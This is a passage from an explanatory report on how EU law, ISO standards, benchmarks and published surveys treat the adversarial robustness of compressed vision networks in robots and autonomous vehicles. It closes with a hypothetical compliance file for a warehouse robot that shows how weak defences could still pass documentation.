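The first date comes from a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the amendment. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive. Its Annex III already requires control systems to withstand intended and unintended outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard. This requirement applies to machinery makers whether or not their machines use AI, but it sets no limit on a neural network's error rate.

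The future AI requirements will cover only machinery that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and that classification depends partly on what the network is for. The amended definition treats a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A network that stops a robot to avoid hitting people clearly qualifies, but one that only chooses the quickest route to a pallet probably does not if a separate safety system prevents collisions.

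A product counts as high-risk only if it also needs an outside assessment before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A maker could argue that a network frozen before sale does not evolve and is therefore not high-risk. That reading would exclude many of the compressed networks that robots run.

Harmonised standards are meant to make such general duties testable. If a maker follows a standard the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements that standard covers. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission asked for standards under the AI Act, including ones on robustness and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. According to the amendment, their preparation was late. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, reported in 2026 that harmonised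 machinery standards covering AI were not yet available. Until they are, machinery makers may rely on any recognised AI Act standards that cover the same requirements.

| Text | Binding? | Pass mark for robustness? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 | No | No, the tester chooses the domain and property |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Not by themselves | No, the maker justifies its own targets |
| ISO 3691-4 | Not by itself | Only for detecting test objects and for hardware reliability |
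| NIST taxonomy | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from the dates above | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, from January 2027 | No |

### Benchmarks that measure speed, and benchmarks that measure robustness

The MLPerf Tiny benchmark for embedded AI sets accuracy targets, but it uses only clean inputs. The industry group MLCommons launched it in 2021 to measure how quickly small devices run standard networks. Its original tasks include detecting a person in a 96 × 96 image and classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. Participants report the time per input and can also report energy use. In the main division, the network must reach 80 per cent accuracy for person detection and 85 per cent for CIFAR-10.

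Such targets can favour the less robust network. The table applies them to the 8-bit networks that Costa and Pinto tested. These are not official MLPerf Tiny results, because the benchmark uses its own procedure.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under transferred AutoAttack | Meets the clean target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 87.5% | 9.8% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 81.8% | 73.2% | No |
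| Person detector, undefended | 91.0% | 2.2% | Yes |
| Person detector, adversarially trained | 78.5% | 81.4% | No |

Robustness benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, Robo3D and MultiCorrupt score networks by their errors on degraded data but not by their speed, so a network that needs a second per frame could rank first. In principle, a tester could easily combine robustness and speed tests by running the same compressed network on the same board for both.

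The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) proposes a framework in which testers would report accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked inputs, along with delay, energy use and closed-loop results such as collision rates. They would also state the attacker's knowledge, the number of trials and the statistical uncertainty. The framework is left for future work and has no results yet. The survey also states that adversarial training and input filters both increase inference time, which is usually incorrect for adversarial training.

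### What surveys count in published tests

Surveys of the research find the same gaps, though they count different things. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) examined eight defences for driving systems. Only three had been tested against any kind of adaptive attack, and only four papers considered how much time the defence added. The sample is small, and later defences such as REIN-EAD and VLAGuard were tested against adaptive attacks.

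*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews peer-reviewed work on attacks against the perception of road vehicles and possible defences. It covers 48 papers from 2019 to 2025, selected from 124 candidates. Of these, 41 included attacks on sensor input and only six included attacks on the step that combines data from different sensors. Most evaluated their attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and fewer confirmed them physically. The survey excludes drones and other robots, so its counts do not describe robotics as a whole.

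Khan and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of the papers proposed either no defence or one against a specific attack. They also report that 16 of the 48 papers proposed defences for several sensors, which would leave 67 per cent, so the two figures do not quite match. They criticise papers that recommend combining sensors without testing whether this stops the attack. Their own demonstration, a combined attack on camera and lidar, was a digital simulation.

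*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, is a broader survey. It started with 1,041 records from five databases and kept 237 papers available by May 2025. Papers had to contain empirical work on adversarial robustness and concern vision models or autonomous systems. Influential preprints were eligible alongside papers from recognised venues. Of the 237, 115 dealt mainly with defences and only 10 with datasets or benchmarks. Few studies tested attacks or defences in a closed loop, and defences against physical attacks lacked a standard benchmark.

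The survey also scores 30 defences out of 5 for real-time use, adaptability to new attacks, interpretability and efficiency. Each criterion is marked from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and the total is the average multiplied by 5, rounded to the nearest half. The scores are based on published results and expert judgement instead of new measurements, so they can be misleading. PatchCleanser received 4.5, which means it got at least half marks for real-time use, and Jedi received 4, but published timings suggest that both are too slow to run on every frame on a moving robot. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues recommend that future papers report running time, lost frame rate and memory use on standard datasets and attacks.

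Poor tests can exaggerate the strength of attacks as well as defences. A printed patch keeps the same pattern when a camera moves around it, but some simulated tests let the pattern vary between views. *ALLUDE* (2026) argues that this overstates the attack's strength and makes defences look weaker than they are. Its test system keeps the scene consistent while varying the detector, the conditions and the camera's path. The study tested 100 of more than 5,400 possible combinations, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each setting's range into equal parts and draws from every part, so that a small sample covers the whole range.

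### The test file for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company starts selling a warehouse robot in the EU in late 2028. An 8-bit network on its embedded computer controls when it stops for people, and the robot counts as high-risk. The delegated acts may differ in detail, but they must reflect Article 15. The last two rows of the table are voluntary tests that a customer might request.

| What the maker documents | Origin | What a weak defence could still pass |
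|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and its metrics, in the instructions | Article 15 | A test on clean images with the defence switched off |
| Results with noise, blur, dust and poor light | Article 15 | An average that hides one dangerous condition |
| Any backup or fail-safe behaviour | Article 15 | A test in conditions that affect neither sensor |
| Resistance to deliberate interference | Article 15 and the Machinery Regulation | Published patches that ignore the defence |
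| Consistent performance after updates | Article 15 | A repeat of the clean-image test |
| Detection of test cylinders | ISO 3691-4 | Plain cylinders with no adversarial pattern nearby |
| A proof of stability | ISO/IEC 24029 | A limit of one grey level, on the 32-bit original |

An average can hide a weakness. If the network finds people in 96 per cent of noisy images, 95 per cent of blurred ones, 94 per cent of dusty ones and 95 per cent of dark ones, but only 40 per cent of those with low sun through a loading door, the average is still 84 per cent, even though the robot would be unsafe at that door every sunny evening.

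The result for deliberate interference could mislead even more. If a maker's defence, like PercepGuard, catches most ordinary attacks but very few adaptive ones, the maker could truthfully document the first result and never run the second test. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions about whether the maker has documented error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions, and a maker with poor results could still answer "yes".

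However, a complete file does not guarantee compliance. Article 15 requires the system itself to be resilient, so an authority could still find a defence inadequate if it fails against an informed attacker. Without an agreed test, the maker and the authority would have to argue about what "appropriate" means for that robot. A customer can write the five questions for any claimed defence into the purchase contract without waiting for them to agree.

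The cylinder test could expose a weakness that the AI requirements do not address directly, provided that the maker runs it at full working speed with the patch filter switched on. A slow filter may prevent the robot from stopping in time, even for a plain cylinder.
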